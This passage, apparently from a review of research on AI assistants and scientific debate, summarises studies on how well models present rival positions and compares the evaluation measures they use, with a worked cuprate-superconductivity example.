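In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their long answers overlapped with an individual expert's about as much as the three experts' answers overlapped with one another, and contained most of the key points the experts had collectively identified. The result is encouraging about completeness, but the experts were appraising individual papers, not describing a debate between theories.

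In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), specialists gave marks out of ten for scientific correctness to answers about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The answers came from ChatGPT 5.1 and from what the paper calls a fringe LLM. Marking for correctness is appropriate when one side is a fringe theory, but on an unresolved question it might lead a specialist to penalise an answer for presenting a rival's view.

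*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested how mid-2026 models weigh conflicting findings. The researchers invented sets of laboratory results that could not all be true. One interpretation fitted more of the results, and another fitted fewer but agreed better with what a biologist would expect. When the researchers stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best-supported interpretation 90 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 96 per cent of the time. When they presented the same constraints as scientific reports, Claude often chose the expected interpretation instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol's choices changed less. If this carries over to real debates, an answer might name every position and still overstate the evidence for the conventional one.

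*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus but took sides when they acted as judges. On scientific debates with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, the judges tended to favour "no". A model that gives balanced answers may therefore not grade other answers even-handedly.

None of these studies was designed to test answers to open questions in AI alignment, and cuprate research is a single field with an unusually long and well-reviewed literature. Assistants may do worse in a younger field, where there are fewer review articles from which to learn the rival positions.

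### One answer under four measures

The main studies reward different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | What earns credit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | An expert finds that the answer alerts readers to different viewpoints | Rival positions, as an overall impression |
| Yifei and colleagues | The answer covers items drawn mostly from a survey article | Completeness |
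| Fane and Surdeanu | The answer acknowledges that a fact is in dispute | Acknowledgement |
| Pan and colleagues | The answer gives both accounts of a fact | Rival accounts, mostly of everyday facts |

Jeong's checklists for unsolved biomedical questions reward evidence and admitted uncertainty, so they combine parts of completeness and acknowledgement.

Suppose an assistant acknowledges that physicists still debate what binds the electron pairs in the cuprates, then devotes 250 words to superexchange, including the 2022 experiment and the main objection to it. The answer might score close to 100 per cent for completeness if the rubric came from a survey section on superexchange. A physicist grading it for balance would probably give it 0, or perhaps 1 for the opening sentence and the objection. It would get only partial credit under a rule that requires every rival account. It covers one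 of the nine mechanisms on the list, so its coverage is 1/9, or about 0.11.
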